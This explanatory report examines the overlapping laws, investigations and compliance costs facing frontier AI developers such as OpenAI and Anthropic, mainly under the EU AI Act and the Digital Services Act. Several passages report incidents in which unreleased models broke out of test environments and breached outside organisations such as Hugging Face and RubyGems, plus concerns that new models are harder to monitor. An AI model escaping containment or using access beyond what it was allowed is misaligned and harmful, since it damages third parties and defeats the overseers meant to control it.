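# The regulatory burden on frontier AI developers: overlapping laws, investigations and their effects

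## Who regulates frontier AI developers, and what counts as overhead

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. They answer to European Union bodies, national regulators, US federal agencies, US states and governments elsewhere, with no single regulator in charge of them. Many of these authorities apply laws on consumer protection, personal data, online platforms or securities that lawmakers wrote without AI models in mind. A smaller set of laws, nearly all from 2024 or later, deals with advanced models directly. Companies, regulators and campaigners disagree about how much overhead this arrangement creates, whether it slows AI development and whether it makes anyone safer, in large part because they count different things as overhead.

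OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, gives an idea of the scale. In early December 2026 it answers to at least these authorities:

- The European Commission's AI Office, under the EU AI Act. It sent OpenAI a formal request for information in October and is still assessing the reply, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.
- The European Commission again, under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on online platforms and search engines. It placed ChatGPT in the law's strictest tier on 31 August, as the law firm Slaughter and May reported.
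- National data protection authorities in the EU, under the GDPR, the EU's general law on personal data.
- The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices and opened an investigation of OpenAI in July 2023, as Fortune (2023) reported.
- The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), with which OpenAI has confidentially filed papers for a stock-market listing.
- A coalition of state attorneys general, 42 of them according to Stan (2026), in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*.
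- Florida's attorney general, who announced an investigation on 9 April, as Fabbro (2026), in *Florida AG Says Launched An Investigation Into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, reported. By June he had sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Tom's Hardware.
- The authorities that enforce California's law on frontier developers and, from January 2027, those of New York and Illinois.
- Courts and regulators of charities, because a nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI. A Fortune (2026) commentary argued that they could still make the company transfer more equity to the foundation.
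- South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT, under that country's AI Basic Act.

The length of this list is a poor measure of the burden, because its entries do not deserve equal weight. The SEC reviews the filings of every company that goes public, and the FTC opened its inquiry more than three years ago. The figure of 42 states comes from press reports. The Associated Press asked a dozen attorneys general about the investigation, and none had replied when it published its story, which Fortune (2026) carried.

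### The kinds of authority

The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces some EU laws itself. Its AI Office supervises providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into their products. The Commission also supervises the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities enforce the GDPR, the EU's personal data law, and the authority in the country where a company has its EU base usually leads. A single ChatGPT feature can therefore concern two teams at the Commission and a national data protection authority.

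Congress has passed no law on frontier models, so US federal agencies use general powers. The FTC goes after deception, and the SEC goes after misleading statements to investors. In June 2026 the government used export controls to block non-US citizens from accessing two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tests models before release under agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but no statute requires them to take part.

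State legislatures have filled part of the gap with laws that make the largest developers publish a safety framework, a document describing how the company assesses and limits severe risks from its models. The White House opposes such laws. A December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the administration recommended that Congress pass a light national law that would preempt, or displace, the states' own.

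State attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, have little need for new statutes because they can investigate and sue, alone or in coalitions, under consumer-protection laws that are decades old. A company can plan for a new statute long before it takes effect, but it can't plan in the same way for a subpoena, which comes with its own questions and deadline.

The main regimes look like this, with the penalty ceilings that the statutes set:

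| Regime | Who enforces it | What triggers coverage | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose AI models | European Commission (AI Office) | Putting such a model on the EU market; stricter tier presumed above 10^25 operations of training compute | 3% of worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Digital Services Act, strictest tier | European Commission | 45 million monthly EU users, then designation | 6% of worldwide yearly sales |
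| Digital Markets Act (DMA) | European Commission | Designation as a "gatekeeper"; OpenAI is not one | 10% of worldwide yearly sales, 20% for repeat offences |
| GDPR | National data protection authorities | Handling personal data of people in the EU | 4% of worldwide yearly sales or €20 million, whichever is higher |
| California S.B. 53 | State attorney general | Training a model above 10^26 operations; fullest duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | $1 million per violation |
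| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | State attorney general | Large frontier developers, above $500 million in yearly revenue | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| State consumer-protection laws | Each state's attorney general | Unfair or deceptive conduct toward residents | Varies; usually a sum per violation |
| FTC Act | Federal Trade Commission | Unfair or deceptive conduct | Usually an order first, then fines per violation for breaking it |
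| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Ministry of Science and ICT | Offering AI in Korea; safety duties for the largest models above 10^26 operations | 30 million won (about $20,300), after an ignored order |

The maximum penalties in the last column vary widely. For a company with $10 billion in yearly sales, the maximum is $300 million under the AI Act and $600 million under the DSA, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California. These maximums are a weak guide to what companies will actually pay, and the AI Office has had its enforcement powers only since 2 August 2026.

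The laws also have different triggers. Compute thresholds depend on the models a company trains, while the DSA's trigger is how many people use a service. OpenAI declared 159.1 million monthly ChatGPT users in the EU, the trade site PPC Land (2026) reported. User numbers could also matter under the DMA, which restricts a few very large technology companies. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) discusses whether OpenAI might one day be one of them.

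### The United Kingdom, South Korea and China

The United Kingdom has no dedicated AI law. Its government has again declined to write one, arguing that the only effect might be to lose the country access to the most advanced models (진, 2026, *AI 경고 쏟아져도 독자 규제법 선 그은 英…"최첨단 AI 접근권만 막힐 듯"*, 7 December). British data protection and online safety law still apply to AI products.

South Korea has had a general AI law in force since 22 January 2026. According to the US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, providers must tell users in advance that they are dealing with generative AI, and may have to label its output. Companies without a Korean office must appoint a local representative if they pass any one of several thresholds, such as a million average daily users in the country. The government is mostly holding off on investigations and fines for at least the first year,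 except after serious harm such as loss of life. The largest models have extra safety duties, which depend on other criteria as well as training compute. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reported that when the law was new, the government thought no existing model anywhere met these criteria, though models of late 2026 may.

China regulates AI through several separate laws and measures. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, January 2026), a survey of more than 40 regulatory documents, lists a cybersecurity law, a personal information law and separate measures on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI services.

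### What overhead consists of

Regulatory overhead is everything a developer spends or forgoes because of rules and investigations. It has five parts: direct spending, staff time, delay, withheld products and uncertainty.

Direct spending, the most obvious kind of overhead, covers outside lawyers, fines, the Korean representative, and the independent evaluators that Illinois will require and California leaves optional.

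Staff time is harder to see from outside, because companies pay for it through ordinary salaries. The FTC's demand to OpenAI gives some idea of the work involved. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, the agency wanted every advertisement or public statement about what the products can do and how accurate they are, every disclosure of their limits, any research on how consumers understood them, and detailed descriptions of how the company marketed them to businesses. To answer, lawyers need help from people in marketing, research and sales, some of whom would otherwise be building products.

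Delay counts only when regulatory work holds up a launch. If a safety report takes six weeks but the engineers need eight more weeks to finish the model anyway, the report takes staff time but doesn't delay the launch. Withheld products are those that a company never offers to, or withdraws from, a particular place or group of people. The June order on Anthropic's models is the clearest example.

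That leaves uncertainty about what the law requires, of which South Korea has an unusually good public record. *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026) reported that eight months after the AI Basic Act took effect, the ministry's help desk had received 461 online queries, 212 of them about the transparency duties. The criteria for "high-impact" AI, a category that matters in fields such as medicine and transport, are still being revised and are due to be published in the first half of 2027, according to 서울신문's *[단독] “AI 늦출 여유 없다”…정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화* (2026). The queries come from all sorts of businesses, so they are evidence of general confusion but provide little information about frontier developers.

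The EU example is more relevant. The AI Office's October request concerned an incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and breached another company, Hugging Face. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the AI Act exempts research and that lawyers dispute whether it covers such incidents at all. Until the dispute is settled, OpenAI has to prepare for either outcome.

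Under this definition, work is overhead only if a company does it because of regulation. Testing whether a model can help someone make biological weapons is not overhead for a company that would have done it anyway, even if a statute now requires the test. Company estimates that count the whole safety department as a compliance cost will therefore be too high.

### How burdens add up

Burdens from several authorities accumulate in three ways: laws duplicate one another's duties, authorities run parallel investigations of the same facts, and duties conflict.

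Frontier laws often duplicate each other's duties, but this adds less work than it seems to. CSIS compared nine frameworks, including six US state bills, the EU's Code of Practice (a voluntary document on how to meet the AI Act's duties) and a set of earlier industry commitments. All nine included four duties: to have a safety framework, publish it, assess risks and mitigate them. A developer can write one framework and use it nearly everywhere, so adding a fourth law of this type to three existing ones increases the work by less than a third.

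Parallel investigations share much less work. Kyrychenko and colleagues point out that a single decision by an AI system can breach several laws at once, so potential penalties add up. The inquiries add up too, because each authority has its own statute, questions and standard for a complete answer, and the company must search its files again for each of them. It can reuse some documents, but usually not the legal argument around them.

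Direct conflicts, where obeying one law means breaking another, are harder to find. The differences in the CSIS comparison are mostly in scope, and a developer can usually handle those by following the stricter rule. Tensions between laws are more common. For example, a regulator worried about children may want a chatbot company to find out how old its users are, while data protection law requires the company to collect as little data about them as it can. Kyrychenko and colleagues also describe a "human oversight paradox", in which rules require human control of systems designed to act on their own. This is a real difficulty, but the conflict is between a rule and a product, so a company would face it even with only one regulator.

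So the total burden can be smaller than the sum of its parts, because the same document can meet more than one requirement. It can also be larger, for two reasons.

Inconsistent definitions are one source of overhead. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations falls into the EU's stricter tier but below the thresholds in California and South Korea. The US state bills define catastrophe by large numbers, such as more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, while the EU also counts rights violations, environmental harm and disrupted infrastructure. New York requires incident reports within 72 hours, while California and the EU Code set deadlines that vary with severity. After an incident, a developer therefore has to check the same facts against several definitions and meet several deadlines. Developers also need different versions of the shared framework, because they may publish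 a redacted one but the EU Code requires them to give the AI Office the full text within five business days of confirming it.

The other reason is that a statement to one authority may end up in front of another, so lawyers have a reason to check every answer against all the earlier ones. OpenAI must disclose the state attorneys general's investigation in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, as Stan noted, so one inquiry creates work under a different body of law. The filings can also draw in attorneys general. In May 2026, ten of them asked the SEC to vet OpenAI's filings carefully, according to Bloomberg's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026). In July, OpenAI itself disclosed the breach that the AI Office is asking about.

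### Training, release and local availability

People who say that regulation slows AI may mean that it delays a model's training, its public release, or its availability in a particular place. One of these delays can happen without the others. For example, a company can finish training a model on schedule, release it in the United States the same month, and release it in Europe six months later. European users then get the model late, although frontier development was not delayed.

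Most of the rules in the table govern a model's release or local availability. The EU Code ties its main deadlines to the date a model goes on the market. The International Trade Administration advises American companies to assess their compliance with Korean rules before launching there. The June order on Mythos and Fable removed access based on citizenship but did not stop Anthropic from training. None of the regimes in the table requires a developer to get permission before a training run. California's S.B. 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. The newer bills in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan all omit this requirement.

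The AI Act's research exemption could matter here. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the summer's incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the Commission takes that position and it holds up, EU law would apply to internal research well before any product exists.

Some delays have nothing to do with law. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos after the model had reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The federal order came two months later, so those two months should not count as regulatory overhead.

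### What firms already did

The benefits of these laws should be counted with the same care. The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, signed by twenty leading AI companies, date from May 2024, more than a year before California passed its law, and already contained the four duties that CSIS found everywhere. CSIS also observes that the heaviest state proposals failed and that the ones that became law mirror industry practice. When a developer that has published a safety framework for years publishes one under S.B. 53, only what changed can be credited to the law, since the company was already publishing a framework.

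Regulation might have a narrower effect. A company can drop a voluntary commitment when it becomes inconvenient, but it cannot drop a statutory requirement. California's law also protects whistleblowers, which the Seoul commitments did not. These changes could be very valuable, though less valuable than everything safety teams do. Costs and benefits have to be measured against the same baseline, so if a company would have written its framework anyway, the framework should not count as either a cost or a benefit of regulation.

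## The EU AI Act and its first information requests

Much of what the EU AI Act requires of frontier developers resembles what the large companies had already promised in Seoul. Since 2 August 2026, however, the European Commission has been able to demand proof that they comply, and to fine a company that refuses or gives a false answer. It sent its first formal demands three weeks after that date.

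### What a provider owes

The duties fall on the "provider". Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable* explains the term as the company that develops a model, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the EU market under its own name, wherever that company is based. As a rule of thumb, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, images or video, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Every frontier model passes that mark easily. For each one, the provider must:

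- write technical documentation and hand it to the authorities when they ask;
- give the companies that build products on the model the information they need;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training content, using the AI Office's template.

A company based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there (Hogan Lovells, *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*, 2024). Free open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties unless they fall into the stricter tier.

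That tier, for models with systemic risk, starts at a presumed 10^25 operations and adds five duties:

1. Notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets the threshold or will meet it. This can happen while the model is still in training.
2. Evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave.
3. Assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, damage to fundamental rights, models that escape human control, and disasters involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials.
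4. Keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay.
5. Protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and intrusion.

These duties have applied since August 2025 to models released since then. Older models have until August 2027 to comply, according to an August 2026 alert by the law firm WSGR. The firm adds that the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment, postponed other parts of the Act but not the start of enforcement in August 2026. Frontier developers replace their models so often that the extra time for older ones helps them little.

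For the big developers, most of the added work is documentation for a regulator. The training-data summary is an exception, since companies had come to treat the contents of their training data as a trade secret and few would have published a summary voluntarily.

### The Code of Practice

The Act states each duty in a few lines. The Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts for the Commission and published in July 2025, breaks the duties into tasks. Its transparency chapter includes a standard form with fields for a model's size, training and uses, so providers don't have to guess what "technical documentation" means. Its copyright chapter covers, among other things, how web crawlers should treat sites that have opted out and where rights holders can complain.

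The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, and it accounts for most of the work of complying. A company writes a safety framework that sets out how much risk it will accept. Before releasing a model, it assesses the model against the framework, often with outside evaluators, and sends the AI Office a report with the results and its reasons for going ahead. After release, it monitors how people use the model. Soares (2026) points out in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that signatories have also promised to reassess risks after serious incidents and to add safeguards when risks stop being acceptable.

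*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI as signatories of the Code. In 2025 xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued at the time that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

Refusing to sign the Code doesn't release Meta from any duty in the Act. Meta has to show that its own methods are an adequate alternative, and the Commission has to assess them without the Code as a shared standard. Under the Commission's guidelines, as Christoph summarises them, signatories receive more trust, while other companies should expect more requests for information and should supply more detail. The Commission must also take Code commitments into account when it sets a fine, so signing can help a company that faces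 one.

The Commission does not name the companies it writes to, so it is hard to know whether Meta has had a harder time than the companies that signed the Code. Signing also has a disadvantage, because regulators can hold signatories to commitments that Meta never made. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators respond to the summer's incidents by checking whether companies had kept their Code commitments.

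### From dialogue to fines

According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office's first tool of choice is informal talks with providers, called "technical compliance dialogues", which it has held since 2025. It may use its formal powers where these are not sufficient.

The European Commission's mildest formal power under the AI Act is to request information. Article 91 requires each request to state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information needed, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. A company's lawyers may answer on its behalf, but the company remains responsible for anything false, incomplete or misleading in the answer.

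If the answers are not good enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts to do it. *Article 92* of the AI Act also allows evaluations to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the office. The Commission can demand access to the model for these evaluations. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a set of procedural rules from July, this access may include source code, the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the computers that host it, and every level of access that the company's own employees have. The Commission can also order a company to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators did.

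This is a much bigger imposition on a developer than a questionnaire, because the weights are its most valuable asset and the same Act obliges it to protect them. The rules require outside experts to follow security protocols and declare their interests, and the developer can object to an expert who lacks independence. But it would still be giving outsiders access to systems that most of its own staff probably can't access.

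Article 93 of the AI Act then lets the European Commission tell a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider can avoid this by offering commitments, which the Commission may make binding before closing the matter.

The procedural rules also let the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage. It needs only an initial finding that the company broke the law. The measures can include keeping a model off the EU market. Of all the powers in this part of the Act, this one is the most able to delay a European launch at short notice.

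The European Commission's *Article 101*, which reproduces the Act as it stood in late July 2026, sets a single maximum fine of 3% of worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. It applies to missing, incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers as well as to breaches of the main duties. Christoph puts the maximum for failing to answer a request, or for denying access to a model, at 1% or €7.5 million, which the law's text does not support. The lower figure probably comes from Article 99(5), which Mishcon de Reya reproduces and which covers false answers to national authorities and to the bodies that certify products. For a company with $10 billion in yearly sales, the maximum fine is $300 million, rather than the $100 million Christoph's figure implies.

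The single ceiling on fines affects how companies treat these letters, because a careless reply can in principle draw as large a fine as an unsafe model if the Commission shows intent or negligence. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written response of up to 50 pages plus annexes. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

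### The requests of August 2026

The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Each was titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler found them less simple than their title suggests. He writes that supervision had been very cooperative before August, and that the requests show the office now expects providers to have worked out which tier their models belong to, drafted their documents, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply.

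More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests, Borak (2026) reported two days later in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. A Commission spokesman told AFP that the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* described the requests as a preliminary step before any formal investigation.

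Providers of the most advanced models had to explain how they secure those models, whether they allow independent outside testing, and how they monitor models after release. Constantin reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told the Scientific Panel that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The wider group of providers faced questions about copyright and training data, and Soares reports that the Commission pressed those that had not published their training-data summaries.

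The Commission did not send the security questions to every leading developer. Virkkunen explained that it had already been in close dialogue with some of them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). The Commission named no recipients, but OpenAI and Anthropic may have been among those left out, because it was already talking to both about their own incidents.

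WSGR advises providers answering an information request to first determine which of their models the rules already cover and record why. They then have to check that the technical documentation, copyright policy, training-data summary and information for downstream companies are complete and consistent with one another. The firm also recommends naming an internal owner for each request and reviewing every reply for legal issues and accuracy.

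A company that signed the Code should already have much of this on file, because the safety and security chapter covers security, outside evaluation and monitoring. For signatories, the August requests were partly a matter of retrieving documents and checking that they were still true. The containment question is harder to answer from existing documents. A lawyer can't say whether a test environment is escape-proof, so the answer has to come from the engineers who run the tests. For a provider that had never written a training-data summary, the copyright track meant doing overdue work, though that burden came more from the Act's duties than from the letter. No company has published the hours it spent on its reply, so the burden of the August round can only be inferred.

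### The July incidents and the EU's response

In July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the breach of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, also during testing. Both companies told EU officials about the incidents, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026). Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported that the Commission was in talks with both companies by 31 July, two days before its new powers began.

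The voluntary stage lasted into the autumn. Both companies handed over documents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a mid-October Euronews report that Constantin summarised. Stanciuc adds that the Commission wanted more detail on the breaches and on whether they had affected any organisation based in the EU. On 9 October, the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, how far people can still monitor new models, and AI that improves itself, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*.

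In November the Commission followed up by asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), which drew on the news site Rapporteur. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. That question goes well beyond the July incidents and made the inquiry partly a general one about the state of the technology. The same safety staff presumably had to help answer both kinds of question.

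Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings against both companies could open that month or in January. But a spokesperson said the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information", according to Stanciuc.

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies under scrutiny, both disclosed what had happened. But Soares recounts that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required about another incident in May, when its models got out of a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. That makes it harder to see the scrutiny as a punishment for honesty. Google disclosed a similar incident at three companies in September, and no public report says that it has received a formal request about it. If that remains so, OpenAI and Anthropic will have a fair complaint about unequal treatment, though the Commission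 may be dealing with Google informally first, as it did with them.

### Whether the Act covers internal tests

Lawyers who doubt the Commission's case start from the Act's research exemption, which excludes "research, testing and development" as long as a model is not on the market or in service, as MLex (2026) reported. The definition of a general-purpose AI model also leaves out models used only for research, development or prototyping before release, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment when something reaches the market. On this reading, the systemic-risk duties don't apply to a model that is never released as a product, even if it attacks another company's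 servers. The argument would be weaker for any model that was already on sale when the test took place.

The Commission replies that the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", beginning with its large pre-training run. Parts of the law support this. The risks that a provider must assess include those that stem from a model's development, according to the text in SpringLex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. The duty to notify can also begin before training ends. These provisions would have little effect if the law applied only after release.

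A defender of the exemption can answer that these provisions cover development only for models that a company later releases. Perversely, a company that abandoned a model after a frightening test would then have fewer obligations to the regulator than one that released a harmless model. But statutes sometimes have perverse results, and the exemption's wording is fairly plain.

The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as trying out an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. Although the incident involved Hugging Face, a real company, the definition describes a deliberate trial, and these models were supposed to stay contained. MLex found it unclear how the limit would apply to an escape, and reported that Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, wanted the Commission to explain its interpretation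 as soon as possible.

Another possible argument is that a developer might have brought an unreleased model under the Act if its engineers were already using it in their work. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model inside a provider's own system can count as being on the market, and that the exception for purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk. The argument is weaker than it looks because it rests on a recital, a passage that helps courts interpret a law but creates no duties. It would also apply only if the company was using the model for something besides testing.

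The Commission's most promising route may be to focus on the other models that OpenAI and Anthropic sell in the EU, rather than the escaped ones. Both companies are undisputedly required to assess the risks of those models and secure them. If a company's test environments fail and it does not notice in time, that is some evidence about how well it assesses and secures everything else. This reasoning could support the view, described by Bloomberg's sources, that the incidents count as a failure of risk assessment.

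The Commission also has a timing problem, because the incidents happened before 2 August, when it gained the power to fine. The duties already existed, but a company could object to being penalised for conduct that carried no penalty at the time. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that a failure continued after that date, or that a company gave a misleading answer in October or November.

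The companies must still reply to the requests, because the Commission may ask for any information it needs to assess compliance and each company has models on the market that the Act plainly covers. The outcome of the dispute affects fines and whether developers must treat an internal test as a regulated activity.

### Staff and results so far

The AI Office had 140 staff in June 2026, 40 of whom worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people in late July. Days later, the Commission announced 38 more people to monitor AI companies, according to *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026).

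Christoph notes that Pour Demain, a think tank that campaigns for full enforcement of the Act, has called for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Even if all 38 newcomers joined the 40 people already working on safety, the total of 78 would be about half that number. There would be fewer than three people for each company that received a request in August, and the same people have to run the compliance dialogues and follow up the incidents.

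A small office could mean a lighter burden, since it can't send many information requests. But it could also prolong the burden, because companies wait for decisions while the regulator reads, and an office that can't test a model has to ask its developer more questions. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, Pour Demain and other groups complain that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check.

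By early December 2026, the Commission had not announced any formal model evaluations, compliance measures or fines under these powers. OpenAI voluntarily gave the Commission access to a new model before the powers took effect, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, and Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos.

The overhead so far therefore consists of documents, staff time and uncertainty, which could last for years. Under the July procedural rules, the Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, but every request for information restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years. If the Act does cover the July incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic could face fines over them until 2036, or later if a court case suspends the period.

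## ChatGPT under several EU laws at once

The AI Act's main duties for OpenAI concern its models, but most people only meet those models inside ChatGPT, and other EU laws apply to the product. In early December 2026 they divide it up like this:

| Part of ChatGPT | Law | Main supervisor | Current position |
|---|---|---|---|
| The models that write the answers | AI Act | AI Office | In force; OpenAI is answering formal requests for information |
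| Web search | DSA | European Commission, with Ireland's media regulator | General duties in force; strictest tier starts at the end of December |
| Personal data | GDPR | Ireland's Data Protection Commission | In force; a court annulled Italy's fine in March |
| Position in the market | DMA | European Commission | Not applied to OpenAI |

Users would have trouble seeing these divisions. Someone who asks ChatGPT about a headache may get an answer that draws on the model's training, a web search and an earlier conversation, with an advertisement below it.

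### Why a chatbot counts as a search engine

The DSA's threshold of 45 million monthly users is about a tenth of the EU's population, and OpenAI has to publish its own count at least every six months. ChatGPT's search function had 11.2 million monthly EU users in the autumn of 2024 and 41.3 million in the six months to March 2025, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*. It passed 120 million in late 2025, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026). The figure in the Commission's designation, 159.1 million, covers the six months to 31 March 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission* (2026). ChatGPT had therefore been over the threshold for many months when the Commission acted, and its user count was about three and a half times the threshold. The newest figure, in OpenAI's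 *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, is 185.6 million.

These numbers cover only people who use search, so ChatGPT's total EU audience is larger. They come from OpenAI, and PPC Land notes that the Commission publishes them without endorsing the method behind them.

The delay arose because lawmakers finished the DSA in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared, and lawyers then argued for years about whether a chatbot could be a search engine. The law defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites on any subject and returns results "in any format", according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. A written answer is a format, so the definition can quite easily cover a chatbot that searches the web. The European Commission's published reasoning, only a few lines long, is that ChatGPT responds to prompts,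 "including by searching the web", and is therefore a "hybrid service" that qualifies, according to its *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*.

The "hybrid" label doesn't settle whether the DSA covers conversations in which ChatGPT never searches. There are precedents for leaving them out. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not its private messaging. It designated WhatsApp only because of its public Channels feature. But the DSA requires a company to assess risks from its service "and its related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could be one of those. The Commission has also said that its new investigative powers extend to related systems where applicable.

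The broader reading seems more workable. The same OpenAI model writes ChatGPT's answers whether or not it has searched the web first, so search is harder to separate from the rest of the service than Snapchat's public posts are from its messages. It would be odd to assess ChatGPT's responses to distressed users only in conversations where it opened a web page. But the Commission hasn't publicly settled the question, and OpenAI has an obvious interest in the narrower reading.

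### The start date and the new duties

Sources give different start dates for the new duties. *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the end of November, PPC Land the end of December, and the Commission "by January 2027". Under Article 33 of the DSA, in the text from the Council of the European Union, the duties apply from four months after the Commission notifies the company. If it notified OpenAI on the day of the designation, 31 August, they start on 31 December 2026. If the notice reached OpenAI a day or more later, they start in January. The end of November is therefore a month too early. The first round of designations also had a four-month gap, with decisions on 25 April 2023 and a deadline of 25 August (VLAIO, *More responsibility, less opacity*, 2023).

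From then on OpenAI must:

- assess the risks of its service by the start date, at least once a year afterwards, and before it launches any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks;
- take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it finds;
- submit to an independent audit every year;
- give researchers access to data;
- keep a public repository of the advertisements it shows, with the advertiser, the targeting and the reach of each, for a year after the advertisement last ran;
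- set up a compliance department that is independent of the business, with a head who reports directly to top management.

The requirement to assess risks before a launch is the most likely to affect when Europeans get new features. Slaughter and May point out that generative AI changes much faster than older online services and that companies have little guidance. OpenAI will have to write an assessment for each release if every new model counts as a function with a critical impact, but far fewer if only features such as long-term memory or shopping count. Either way, OpenAI can launch without the Commission's approval, so the assessments need not cause a delay.

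OpenAI has something to put in the advertising repository only because it chose to show advertisements. It began showing them to European users of its free and cheap plans in August 2026, weeks before the designation.

Researchers may be slow to gain access to data. Those vetted by a national regulator can ask for internal data, but in Germany researchers had filed eight applications by the end of 2025 and withdrawn six of them, according to PPC Land. Other researchers can collect whatever is public on a service's interface, which will yield much less for ChatGPT than for a social network because ChatGPT conversations are private.

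OpenAI must send its risk assessment to the Commission promptly, but it need not publish the assessment until three months after it receives the audit report, and it can remove confidential material from the published version. If the first audit takes most of 2027, the public may not see the first assessment until early 2028.

The DSA also imposes a supervisory fee, capped at 0.05% of a company's worldwide net income, so a company that makes a loss, as OpenAI has, would owe nothing. Fines are more serious. The Commission fined the shopping platform Temu €200 million in May 2026 for a poor risk assessment, almost exactly two years after designating it, and fined AliExpress €550 million in July. If ChatGPT followed Temu's timetable, its first DSA fine would come in late summer 2028.

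### One risk under three laws

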